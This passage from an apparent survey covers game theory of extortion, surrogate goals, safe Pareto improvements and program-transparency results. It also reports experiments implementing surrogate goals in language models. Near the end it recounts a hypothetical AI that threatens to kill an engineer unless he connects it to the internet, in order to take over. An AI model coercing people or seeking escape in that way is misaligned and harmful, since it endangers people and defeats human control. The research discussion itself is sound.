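The criminal's prospects are the same in both rows, but the firm's loss from refusing falls from 5 to 0. How much the firm saves overall depends on DEFAULT. REFUSER's average loss per threat falls from 5 to 0, and PARTIAL_CONCEDER's falls from 4.62 to 1.52. A program that always concedes saves nothing because it never suffers the punishment. Baumann states that a surrogate goal only prevents the worst outcome and does not stop extortion. An agent can combine it with other defences.

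Anyone with money can burn it, so without the condition about cost, even a stranger with no access to the firm's files could extort the firm. Baumann wants a surrogate goal to be "threatener-neutral", meaning it makes threats neither more nor less attractive. If it makes threats more attractive, the agent will lose more to extortion. If it makes them less attractive, threateners have a reason to punish agents for adopting it, and they would aim that punishment at the real goal.

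Neutrality is hard to maintain because costs change; platinum, for instance, may become cheap to mine. Baumann therefore suggests tying the surrogate to the real goal, so that threats against both become easier or harder together. He also wants the surrogate goal not to interfere with anything else the agent does. A program that tried to prevent money from being burned in all circumstances might waste its owner's resources fighting ordinary fires, so it is better if the goal applies only to threats. But then the program has to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which is difficult.

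### Why a threatener might still aim at the real goal

If the target answers both threats in the same way, the criminal has no reason to prefer either and may threaten the files. To remedy this, Oesterheld and colleagues mention making the target slightly less likely to concede to threats against the real goal. If the target concedes with probability x, the criminal's average payoff is 4x − 2.5(1 − x) = 6.5x − 2.5. If it concedes one percentage point less often when he threatens the files, his average payoff is 0.065 lower than if he threatens the surrogate goal. The drawback is that a criminal who has never heard of surrogate goals will still threaten the files, and the program will then concede slightly less often than its owner would otherwise have wanted.

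A small difference may not be enough if the criminal knows things that the firm does not. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that carrying out a threat against the real goal may hurt the threatener less than the target thinks. Suppose this criminal would lose only 4 by destroying the files, although the firm believes he would lose 5. If the firm concedes half the time, threatening the files earns him 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 on average, while threatening to burn 5 earns him only 0.75. The firm could get him to threaten burning instead by taking a threat to burn 4 as seriously as one to burn 5. But this would also make threats more profitable for criminals who really would lose 5 by destroying the files. The share of targets that must concede for their threats to break even would fall from 38.5% to 2/(4 + 2) = 33.3%.

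A threatener may also want to threaten both goals at once to increase the pressure. To address this, Baumann proposes a surrogate goal without an upper limit. If Alice minds large spheres more than small ones, Bob can increase the pressure by threatening a larger sphere instead of adding a death threat. Threats that affect several people are harder to deflect. Alice's relatives also want her to live, so a death threat puts pressure on the whole family, while a sphere threat affects only Alice. Unless the relatives adopt matching surrogate goals, Bob may do better with the death threat.

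Bob must also believe that Alice cares about the sphere. People usually infer what others value from what they do. Baumann notes that an agent that never spends resources on its surrogate goal therefore gives observers no evidence that it has one, but spending resources on the goal wastes them. Readable code provides this evidence without the waste, because the criminal can run DEFLECTOR against both kinds of threat and compare its responses. If he doesn't believe the results and threatens the files, the firm is no worse off than it would be without the surrogate goal.

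The most awkward difficulty is the firm's incentive to refuse. Once the criminal is threatening only his own money, the firm loses 4 by conceding and nothing by refusing, so its owner would prefer the program to refuse. But if the program refused only threats to burn money, the criminal would go back to threatening the files. DEFLECTOR prevents this by hiding the difference between the two threats from DEFAULT, but the owner could still choose a DEFAULT that refuses more often. If a share r of threats are against the files, a program that always refuses loses 5r per threat on average, and one that always concedes loses 4. Refusing loses less once more than a fifth of threats are against money.

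A criminal who expects this has a reason to reject the arrangement. He gets 4 if the firm is sure that he will threaten its files, because it then does better to concede, but he loses 2.5 on average if the firm is sure that he will burn money, because it then refuses. So he may submit a program that threatens only files. The firm could try to reassure him by publishing DEFAULT first and adding the deflecting part later, so that he could check that DEFAULT had not changed. But he would still have to believe that the firm didn't already have the surrogate goal in mind when it wrote DEFAULT.

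Baumann discusses a related objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky. An agent that has really acquired a new goal has something new to lose, so it has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate, or to delete it. Baumann answers that the agent could commit itself to keeping the goal. He adds that an agent that chooses whole policies would not need to change its goals, because it could follow the policy of taking such threats seriously. DEFLECTOR is a policy of this kind, and in a program game its owner cannot edit it after submitting it.

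### Improvements that need no forecast

A surrogate goal is an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how all players bargain that makes no one worse off, however they would have bargained originally, and makes someone better off in at least one case. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced this idea in 2022 and generalized it in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025). They imagine someone who must decide whether two friends, Alice and Bob, will play Chicken or receive $5 each. The better choice depends on how Alice and Bob would play Chicken, but the game has several equilibria and their play may be impossible to predict.

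Some games can be compared without predicting how they will be played. Suppose the alternative is a second game of Chicken with the same structure, in which both players prefer every outcome to the matching outcome of the first game. Alice and Bob should then be better off with the second game, however they would have played the first. Oesterheld and Conitzer reach this conclusion from two assumptions. The first is that players never use strictly dominated actions, so deleting these doesn't change how they play. The second is that players treat two games alike if they differ only in the names of the actions and the scale on which each player's payoffs are measured.

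In the demand game, DEFAULT faces the same decision whether or not the firm has a surrogate goal. If DEFAULT would have conceded, the payoffs remain (4, −4). If it would have refused and been punished, they change from (−5, −10) to (−5, 0). Nobody needs to know which would have happened. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a target who instead offered the threatener a fixed sum to go away would have to work out how much the threatener could otherwise expect to get. If a firm paid 2 to a criminal who would never have threatened it, the firm would lose 2 and gain nothing.

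Both sides can also soften a conflict together. If two countries would otherwise go to war over a territory, they could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as the war would have. Both would then avoid the destruction of the war.

### A program that renegotiates

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, build this kind of joint improvement into the programs themselves. Each owner writes an ordinary program, called the default, and adds a rule that replaces bad outcomes with better ones. The rule must never make either player worse off. In simplified form, the whole program looks like this:

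```
RENEGOTIATOR(other_code):
1   if other_code is also a renegotiation program:
2       outcome = what the two defaults do against each other
3       if both rules replace outcome with the same improvement:
4           return this player's part of the improvement
5       otherwise:
6           return this player's part of outcome
7   otherwise:
8       return what this player's default does against other_code
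```

Suppose the threatener's default is THREATENER and the target's is REFUSER, and both rules replace "refuse and punish" with "refuse and spare". In line 1, each program checks that the other is built in the same way. In line 2, each computes that the defaults would lead to a punished refusal, with payoffs (−5, −10). In line 3, each finds that the two rules agree. In line 4, the target's program refuses and the threatener's program spares the target, so both players get 0.

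If the rules had named different improvements, both programs would have gone to line 6, and the target would have refused and been punished. If the target's owner had submitted REFUSER without renegotiation, the threatener's program would have skipped to line 8 and run THREATENER, which would have punished the refusal.

The check in line 1 must be strict, because each program relies on the other's default in lines 2 and 6. Without a strict check, a player could submit a program that displays a harmless default and then does something else. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that programs can verify whether another program's text follows the template.

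DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a willingness to renegotiate never lowers an owner's expected payoff if the owner is certain that nobody will see it as weakness and punish it. Here, not punishing it means that if two programs fail to renegotiate with each other, each treats the other just as it would treat the other's default alone. This is a form of *participation independence*, in which a program bargains equally hard whether or not the other side takes part in renegotiation.

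The proof covers each opponent that an owner considers possible. If the opponent's program doesn't renegotiate, it responds to the owner's program as it would to the default, so nothing changes. If it does renegotiate but the rules disagree, both programs return to their defaults, and again nothing changes. If the rules agree, both players get at least as much as before. Renegotiation therefore never leaves an owner worse off, and if owners prefer it whenever it makes no difference, they will all include it.

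The owners' beliefs about each other can be wrong. DiGiovanni and colleagues use the notion of a *subjective equilibrium*, in which each owner's program is the best choice given that owner's beliefs. In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. The owners get 3 and 1 if they meet in the first slot, 1 and 3 in the second, 1 each in the third, and nothing if they don't meet. Each owner expects the other's assistant to give way to one that insists on its owner's preferred slot, so both assistants insist and no meeting takes place. With a rule that schedules the meeting in the third slot when the assistants would otherwise fail to agree, each owner gets 1.

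### A guaranteed minimum

The two rules must specify the same improvement, but the players may disagree about which one. In place of a punished refusal, the target would prefer (0, 0) and the threatener would prefer (4, −4). This disagreement is a new form of the original bargaining problem, and researchers call it the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by having each program announce a set of improvements it would accept. If the sets overlap, the programs use a fixed rule to pick an improvement from the overlap such that no other improvement there is better for both players. If the sets don't overlap, the defaults stand. The players must use the same rule, but agreeing on one is no harder than agreeing on a programming language, because any advantage a rule gave a player could equally be built into the sets.

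Under some further assumptions about beliefs, each player is then guaranteed its lowest payoff among the *efficient* outcomes, which are those where neither player can do better without hurting the other. In the demand game, the efficient outcomes are (0, 0), (4, −4) and all weighted averages of the two. Any outcome with some punishment is inefficient, because both players would gain by leaving it out. Among the efficient outcomes, the threatener's lowest payoff is 0 and the target's is −4, so the guarantee is (0, −4).

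The players can reach this point with a lottery that has a 40% chance of no concession and no punishment, a 33.3% chance of a concession, and a 26.7% chance of punishment after a refusal. The average payoffs are

threatener: 0.333 × 4 − 0.267 × 5 = 0,

target: −0.333 × 4 − 0.267 × 10 = −4.

If the target can burn money, the threatener could also spare it while the target burns 4. Either way, the threatener does as well as if it had made no threat, and the target does as well as if it had conceded. Both do better than when RANDOM_THREATENER meets REFUSER, which gives them (−2.5, −5). But together they still waste 4, since each would get 2 more at (2, −2), for example.

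To see why the players would accept this point, suppose they would otherwise end up with a punished refusal. The target's program adds to its set every outcome that gives the threatener exactly 0 and the target at least −4. The threatener's program adds every outcome that gives the target exactly −4 and the threatener at least 0. The only outcome that both programs add is (0, −4).

Neither player gives up a bargaining advantage by doing this. If the target also added (2, −2), a threatener that would have settled for (0, 0) could remove (0, 0) from its own set and hold out for the extra 2. The points the target adds give the threatener no reason to do that, because none gives it more than 0. The theorem requires owners to be certain that opponents will reason this way and won't withdraw better offers in response.

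The sets must also depend on the opponent's program. Suppose a threatener would have agreed to punish only a fifth of refusals, which gives payoffs of (−1, −2). If the target's set always included (0, −4), the picking rule might select that point instead, and the target would get −4 rather than −2. The target's program therefore adds only points that leave neither player worse off than they would otherwise have been.

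DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no more than this minimum can be guaranteed in general. Even if the players renegotiate over many rounds and improve the outcome in each, each player may believe that the other will give up almost everything in the last round. Each then makes only tiny concessions, and they finish barely above the minimum.

### When conflict becomes cheap

These results compare a program with and without renegotiation while the other player's program stays fixed. They do not show which defaults owners will choose once they expect renegotiation, and those defaults may well be tougher. If both rules turn a punished refusal into an unpunished one, the threatener loses nothing by threatening targets that refuse. It then breaks even if no target concedes, whereas before it needed 38.5% of targets to concede at p = 0.5. The target also has less reason to concede, because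 it can refuse without being punished.

Renegotiating to (0, −4) removes only some of this temptation. A target that refuses now loses 4, the same as if it had conceded, so it gains nothing by refusing a threat it is sure to face. A threatener whose demand is refused now gets 0 instead of losing 2.5. If the threatener's owner has already chosen a program, the target is better off renegotiating, because it loses 4 rather than 5. But if the owner reads the target's code before choosing, a target that relies on REFUSER to discourage threats weakens its deterrent by agreeing to renegotiate. A program that accepts (0, −4) after every failed negotiation, however the other side behaved, lets a threatener make its largest demand without risk.

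A surrogate goal still deters threats because the criminal burns his money after a refusal. He would prefer to keep the money, and the firm wouldn't mind, but then he would lose nothing by making the threat. Because of this loss, the threatener gets −2.5 after a refusal, which is less than the guaranteed minimum of 0.

### Side payments and burned money

Sauerberg and Oesterheld study improvements that players can make without giving an agent a different goal. They use a *token game*, in which the players choose between symbolic moves, for instance by writing them on paper and revealing them at the same time. The moves themselves have no effect, but the players have committed in advance to real actions that depend on the moves they reveal.

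One example is a game of Chicken in which the second driver has a third option, backing out completely. This gives the first driver 8 and the second driver 0, whatever the first driver does. The second driver always does better by swerving, so would never back out in the ordinary game. But backing out gives the highest total payoff, which the drivers can share if they can pay each other.

| Moves | Ordinary payoffs | Token game payoffs | What the drivers do |
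|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second backs out, first pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second backs out, first pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second backs out, first pays 4 |

The token game moves every payoff halfway to 5. The drivers therefore face the same strategic problem and should choose the same moves, but no outcome is worse for either driver and most are better. They can still end up with "dare, dare", but each then gets −2 on average instead of −9.

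Burning money can also help, even though it only destroys value. The token game has to preserve the pattern of payoffs in the original game, but sometimes the only way to improve an outcome for one player gives the other too much to fit that pattern. Burning the excess restores it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in two-player games where a token game without burning cannot produce an improvement, one with burning can benefit at most one player.

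By their theorems, neither burning nor payments would help if the two owners in the demand game chose directly whether to submit THREATENER and whether to concede. The outcomes (0, 0) and (4, −4) both have the highest possible total, so no token game can raise one player's payoff in either without lowering the other's, and both outcomes must stay as they are. A rescaling that leaves two of a player's payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, including the −10 for a punished refusal. A surrogate goal avoids this obstacle because the firm's program plays the game in its owner's place. The program treats burned money as a loss of 10, while the owner loses nothing.

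The owners could still get help from an outside investor. In another scheme by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, the players choose moves but always take the actions with the highest total payoff. If their chosen moves would have led to a lower total, they pay the investor the difference. In the demand game, the threatener would spare a target it had chosen to punish for refusing, and the threatener would then pay the investor 5 and the target would pay 10. An investor who sees a 10% chance of this might pay up to 1.5 for the contract in advance. At that price, the players would get 0.75 each and be better off by that amount in every case, and nobody would destroy any files. The players must not learn the price before they choose their moves, because they could infer from it what the investor expects.

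To find out how often such improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player.

| Type of commitment | Games with a safe Pareto improvement |
|---|---|
| Agents with changed goals | 6.4% |
| Agents with changed goals, plus payments | 12.1% |
| Plain token game | 9.0% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% |

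Payments help token games most, but in 33% of all games the only improvements they made possible benefit a single player. Agents with changed goals offered fewer improvements, but they also left the players less to dispute, since both nearly always preferred the same improvement. Random payoffs do not specifically resemble extortion, so these percentages are better for comparing the methods than for estimating how often one would help a real target.

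### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can act on a surrogate goal when they make decisions for a user. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an entry in its directory. In the matching surrogate threat, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. They sampled each model's answer 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it would concede. A method for implementing the surrogate goal succeeded if the model conceded to the surrogate threat as often as it had originally conceded to the ordinary one.

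They compared three main approaches. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. Another was fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples. Here the examples paired surrogate threats with the model's answers to the corresponding ordinary threats. The last approach split the task into three separate requests. The model first checked whether the text contained a surrogate threat, then translated any such threat into an ordinary one, and finally answered the translation without seeing the original or any mention of surrogate goals. DEFLECTOR works the same way. The separation matters because a model may be less likely to concede if its input shows that the threat is a surrogate and that the user will therefore not be harmed.

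Fine-tuning matched the original answers most closely, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt far worse. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. It did better when they trained it on its own answers than on those of the stronger GPT-4. With the three-step method, GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results.

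The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The researchers tested for these with 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat, so a surrogate goal should not affect the model's behaviour. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by about 1–5%, depending on the model, compared with a little over 5% for the simple prompt, about 9% for fine-tuning, and more than 10% for the simple prompt without reasoning first. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus noticeably worse on tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it did not lower GPT-4's scores. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had at most a very small effect on these tests.

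In early trials, some models never conceded to any threat. This would have made the test trivial, because a model that never concedes already treats surrogate and ordinary threats alike. The researchers therefore told the models to concede to highly effective threats, as well as not to give in to pointless ones. The results show how consistently the models answered under those instructions. The models came from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, so simple prompting may work better with newer models.

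The experiment included no threateners, so it did not test whether a threatener would switch to the surrogate goal. A threatener who can inspect the target might find the three-step method easier to trust than fine-tuning, because the code that separates the steps is short and readable, while the effects of fine-tuning are spread through the model's weights. The threatener would still have to check that the model translates threats accurately.

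The models could also choose only between conceding and refusing, while real targets have more options. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a business responds to a threat of negative advertising by preparing a positive campaign of its own. If the threatener says it will burn money instead, the equivalent response is unclear. A positive campaign would be wasted, but a target that avoids spending money on one is no longer treating the two threats alike.

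## When only one side's code can be read

A surrogate goal deflects threats only if the threatener can read the target's program, and a policy of refusal deters only threateners who know about it. In a program game each side can read the other's program, but in other settings sometimes only one side can. A criminal can study a firm's published policy on ransoms while staying anonymous, and an analyst can take apart a piece of ransomware whose author knows nothing about the firms it will reach. In the demand game, the side whose program is readable can have the advantage over the side that can read it.

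Suppose only the target's program can be read. The threatener can tell the target anything, but the target can't check it. The target's owner submits a program that nobody can change afterwards, and the threatener reads it before deciding whether to make a threat. If the program is REFUSER, the threatener would lose 2.5 on average by making a real threat with p = 0.5 and would gain nothing by bluffing. It therefore makes no threat, and the payoffs are (0, 0), the best outcome the target can get.

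Now suppose only the threatener's program can be read. It can observe whether the target concedes, but it can't read the target's code. The threatener's owner submits a program that punishes refusals with p just above 0.4. The target reads it and concedes, since it would do slightly worse by refusing. The payoffs are (4, −4).

In both cases, the side that can read the other's code learns what the other has committed to, but by then it can only choose the best reply. The advantage goes to the side that commits first and has its code read. A readable program loses this advantage if it simply picks the best action when its turn comes.

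| Readable side | What its program does | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Refuses every threat | 0, 0 |
| Target | Picks whichever reply looks cheaper | 4, −4 |
| Threatener | Punishes refusals with p just above 0.4 | 4, −4 |
| Threatener | Picks its best action after the target's answer | 0, 0 |

In the second row, the target's program predicts from the available evidence whether a refusal will be punished. The threatener can read which evidence would make it predict punishment, and then provide that evidence. In the last row, the target can read that the threatener won't punish a refusal, so it refuses.

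*Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions the same argument in terms of prediction. If only one player can predict the other, the predictable player may benefit, because the predictor can verify that player's commitments. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system that can simulate Bob, an engineer, demands that he connect it to the internet. It threatens to kill him if he refuses and it later takes over by other means. Bob is the readable side, but a person cannot submit REFUSER, and the author suspects that most people would give in unless they had prepared. One way to prepare is to make sure someone can deactivate the system.

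### Committing in a fixed order

In *Commitment and Extortion*, Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007) study players who commit one after another, each knowing the earlier commitments. They define an *extortion* as a list of commitments, one for each player, in which every commitment is the best that player could make given the earlier ones. A player's best commitment depends on how the later players will respond, so the calculation runs backwards from the last player to the first.

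"Extortion" here has a broader meaning than usual, since it can also involve promises. With two players, the first to commit starts with the outcome it likes best and promises to do its part if the other player does too. It threatens to answer anything else with the response that would hurt the other player most. If these threats are not enough to make the other player comply, it tries its next-best outcome.

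The types of commitment differ in what they can depend on. An *unconditional* commitment fixes an action, while a *conditional* one depends on the actions of players who commit later. An *inductive* commitment depends on those players' commitments, which makes a difference only with three or more players. Players may also be able to commit to randomizing. Harrenstein and colleagues illustrate the differences with this game, in which Row's payoff comes first:

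| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Without commitments, Column plays left, which is better for Column whatever Row does. Row then plays top, and each gets 2. If Column can commit first, the result depends on the type of commitment available.

| Column's commitment | Row's best reply | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Top | 2 |
| Right | Bottom | 1 |
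| Left with probability just under 3/4 | Bottom | Just under 2.5 |
| Right if Row plays top, left if Row plays bottom | Bottom | 3 |

The last commitment contains a threat, because answering top with right gives Column 0 instead of 2. The threat works because Row prefers 1 to 0.

In the demand game, the two sides need different types of commitment. The target only has to commit unconditionally to refusing. The threatener gains nothing by committing unconditionally to punishing, because the target would then refuse anyway. It has to commit to punish if the target refuses and not to punish if the target concedes. If players could only make unconditional commitments, extortion would therefore fail whoever went first.

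Committing first to a fixed move can be a disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to rock loses to paper, but a player who commits to playing whatever beats the opponent's move always wins. Harrenstein and colleagues prove that in two-player games with conditional commitments, a player never does worse by committing first than by committing second.

This no longer holds with three players. In the counterexample, two allies always receive the same payoff, but only one of them can hurt the third player. If that ally commits first, it can use a threat to force the third player to accept a payoff of 1, and the allies get 2 each. If the harmless ally commits first and the third player second, the third player can secure 2, and the allies get 1 each. The harmless ally therefore does better by letting its partner go first.

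Harrenstein and colleagues also prove that every order of commitment has at least one extortion with an efficient outcome. If every player would prefer a different outcome, the players can keep the same threats and promise that outcome instead. In the demand game, both orders lead to efficient outcomes, and nobody carries out a punishment. But the result assumes that the players commit in a known order, and the paper doesn't address how the players arrive at one.

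### When it helps to simulate an opponent

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other. The simulator learns exactly what the other player will do and then plays its best response. The other player doesn't find out whether it has been simulated.

In their main example, Alice considers letting a company's AI assistant manage her $100,000. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the company takes everything. Without simulation, Alice expects it to defect and keeps her money in the bank. If she can simulate the assistant for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which the company instructs it to defect only 7% of the time. Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking. On average, she gains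 $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation that takes few resources can benefit both players whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is lack of trust in the simulated player. As in the example of Bob's robot, this can fail if the simulator learns only the odds. In other games, simulation can benefit only one player or neither.

| Game | Payoffs without simulation (simulator first) | Effect of cheap simulation | Who benefits |
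|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting an assistant | 0, 0 | Alice can check the assistant first | Both |
| Guessing the other player's number | Opposite interests | The simulator always guesses correctly | Simulator |
| "Commitment game" | 2, 1 | Payoffs can become 1, 2 | Simulated player |
| Joint business with a password | 100, 100 | The partners no longer cooperate | Neither |

In the last game, one partner protects its profits with a four-letter password. The other partner wouldn't risk guessing it, because a wrong guess leads to prison. But if it could simulate the first partner's choice, it would learn the password and steal the money. The first partner foresees this and never joins the business. Later work by Kovařík and colleagues on unpredictable randomisation shows that when cooperation depends on privacy, players can do better if simulation reveals only the odds of each choice. A simulator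 would then learn that the password is random, but not what it is.

The commitment game is the closest to extortion. Without simulation, the simulated player has one action that is better whatever the simulator does, and the simulator's best reply to it gives the simulator 2 and the simulated player 1. With simulation, the simulated player can choose its other action, because the simulator will see this and adapt. The simulator then gets 1 and the simulated player gets 2. Simulation can therefore hurt the simulator even though it is free and optional.

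Kovařík and colleagues also discuss games such as Chicken that have one equilibrium favouring each player. If someone pays the simulator enough that it always simulates, the equilibrium that favours the simulator disappears. The same happens in the demand game if the threatener's owner chooses between a binding threat and no threat, and the target's owner chooses between conceding and refusing. The payoffs are (4, −4) if the target always simulates the threatener, and (0, 0) if the threatener always simulates the target. Whether this hurts the simulator depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached.

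### Choosing not to read

A target that can't read the threatener's code gives the same answer whatever the code contains. The threatener's owner therefore gains nothing by including a punishment, and the players get (0, 0), as in the plain game. If the threatener would otherwise commit first and the target would read its code, the target would give up a payoff of up to 4 to be unable to read it.

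However, the target will find it hard to stay ignorant if it can still read the threatener's program. Suppose the target thinks there is a 30% chance that the program punishes refusal with probability p = 0.5. If the target refuses without reading, it loses 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 on average. If it reads first and concedes only when it finds a threat, it loses 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so reading saves it 0.3. If punishment is certain, reading saves 0.3 × (10 − 4) = 1.8. A threatener that expects the target to read its program has a reason to include the threat.

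A target that is sure there is no threat gains nothing by reading, so it won't read if doing so lowers its payoff even slightly. "No threat and no reading" is therefore an equilibrium. This fits a general result by Kovařík and colleagues that an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes remains an equilibrium when simulation is introduced, unless simulation is subsidised. But the equilibrium gives the target little protection, because the threatener can try to make sure that the target reads.

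A threatener could pay to have its code read. If it gains 4 from being read, it could offer 1 to anyone who opens the code. Kovařík and colleagues doubt that such subsidies work well in practice, since someone who is paid to analyse a program is tempted to save effort and keep some of the money. A target that wants to stay ignorant could take the payment without reading the code.

The threatener could also send information that the target can't avoid. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists whether an agent can make another receive an unwanted message as one factor that affects extortion. It also notes that a threatener can show commitment by carrying out part of a threat. For example, a firm that leaves a threatening letter unopened will probably still notice if a tenth of its files disappear.

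Not reading the threatener's code protects the target only if the threatener believes that the target doesn't read it. The target could prove this by publishing a program that never reads its input. But its own code would then be readable, and it could just as well publish REFUSER. With either program, the target's owner must be unable to intervene after learning of a threat some other way.

Ignorance also has a disadvantage that REFUSER can avoid. A program that never reads its input can't recognise a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma or accept a useful offer. In the earlier example, the criminal promises not to sell the firm's files to a competitor if the firm pays 4. A firm that can verify the promise should pay the 4, while a firm that reads nothing loses 10.

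### Hiding how much punishment would hurt

A target's code may reveal its payoffs as well as its policy. Suppose that 70% of firms have good backups and would lose only 3 if a criminal destroyed their files. These firms would never pay 4 to prevent this, but the other 30% would lose 10 and can be made to pay. If the criminal can't tell them apart, he would lose about 0.2 per firm by making a threat with p just above 0.4 (0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.2), so he threatens nobody. If he can read each firm's losses in its code, he threatens only the vulnerable firms and collects 4 from each.

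Firms with backups may nevertheless want to reveal them. If only half of all firms had backups, threatening everyone would earn the criminal about 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 per firm. Each firm with backups would refuse and lose about 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average. It could avoid this loss by proving that it has backups. If all these firms did so, the criminal could infer that the firms that stayed silent were vulnerable. Economists call this *unraveling*.

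Unraveling can fail if the proof also reveals something the other side can exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which one country offers another a division of some territory without knowing whether the other's army is strong. The second country could let in inspectors to prove that its army is strong, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. The first country would launch a sneak attack if it knew the weak point, but wouldn't risk one if it had to guess. A strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out. If the first country thinks strength unlikely enough, it offers less than a strong country will accept, and they go to war. A firm has the same problem if an inspector who verifies its backups could also tell the criminal where to find them.

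DiGiovanni and Clifton propose committing to a program that, in simplified form, reveals its owner's information only if the other program will reveal its owner's information too and play its part in an agreed outcome. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other player. The two countries could then agree on a division based on the army's true strength, and a program would rule out the sneak attack.

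They prove that with such commitments, the players can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could expect when punished. This includes every efficient outcome. But like the earlier folk theorems, their result does not determine which outcome the players will reach or rule out extortion.

DiGiovanni and Clifton point out a problem with conditional disclosure when players exchange source code. The other side may be able to read private information in the code before any condition applies. They suggest splitting the program into modules, so that its owner can show the strategy without the private information. Alternatively, each side could put a copy of its program in a secure box. The copies would read each other's code and report only what the programs had agreed to disclose, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried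 to send out anything else.

Keeping information in a separate module may not hide it from a reader who can run the program. Suppose the target concedes whenever it expects to lose less by conceding than by refusing, and keeps the harm h in a hidden module. The threatener can run the program against threats with different values of p. If the answer changes from "refuse" to "concede" at p = 0.4, the harm must be 4/0.4 = 10, and the threatener also knows the lowest probability that will work. REFUSER gives the same answer to every threat, so running it reveals nothing about its owner's losses.

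### Partial transparency

In many cases, a program's opponent has some information about it but can't read all of its code. Duclaux and colleagues model these cases by giving each program a *belief* about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief is a list of programs that the opponent might be, with a probability for each. Under full transparency, the opponent's actual program has probability 1, while under no transparency the belief is the same whatever program the opponent submits.

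They tested eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, including ones that always cooperate, always defect, or cooperate only after finding a proof that the opponent will. They adapted each program to partial information with a *caution* level between 0 and 1. At caution 0.8, for example, a program cooperates only if it assigns a total probability of at least 80% to opponents it would cooperate with if it knew who they were. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, and varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

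For each combination, they computed the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. Full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With caution at 0.8 and information about how programs behave, every equilibrium gave mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it.

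| Caution | Transparency needed, information about behaviour | Transparency needed, information about program text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below the threshold, populations almost always ended in mutual defection, but in a few narrow ranges of low transparency they cycled without settling. These results assume one answer to an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, which affects a few of the match-ups. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

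These experiments concern the Prisoner's Dilemma, not threats, so the thresholds don't carry over to the demand game. But Duclaux and colleagues also prove a more general theorem. Suppose each player can always switch to a program that acts differently without changing what the opponent's program learns. Then equilibria in which nobody randomizes have the same outcomes as in the base game. In the demand game, that outcome is (0, 0).

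The *target's* ability to switch unnoticed matters most here. If it can refuse while appearing to concede, for instance by paying with convincing counterfeit money, it saves 4 and escapes punishment. Secret changes by the threatener do not rule out extortion in the same way, because the threatener gains nothing by removing the punishment from its code if the target meets its demand. But the target is then paying because of a punishment it can't confirm is there.

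Tests don't fully solve this problem because, as Duclaux and colleagues note, they deter bad behaviour only if the program can't distinguish them from the real interaction. A threatener that could tell the difference might punish every refusal in a test and none in the real game. Targets would then concede as if the threat were real, and the threatener would lose nothing when one occasionally refused.

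Suppose the target in the demand game thinks there is a chance b that the threat is binding, and that a bluffing threatener never punishes. Refusing then loses the target 10pb on average, so it concedes only if b is more than 0.4/p. A threatener that doesn't know whether it faces REFUSER or a target that always concedes can use the earlier break-even shares. At p = 0.5, it needs a 38.5% chance of a concession, so it holds back if the chance of REFUSER is above 61.5%.

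| Punishment probability p | How sure the target must be that the threat is binding before it concedes | How sure the threatener must be that the target will refuse before it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 61.5% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 44.4% |

A threatener that can reveal little of its code can make up for this by raising p. At p = 0.5, it has to convince the target that the threat is very probably binding, while at p = 1 it can succeed even if the target thinks a bluff is more likely. But the higher p is, the more the possibility of meeting a refuser deters the threatener.

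## When both sides can commit and read

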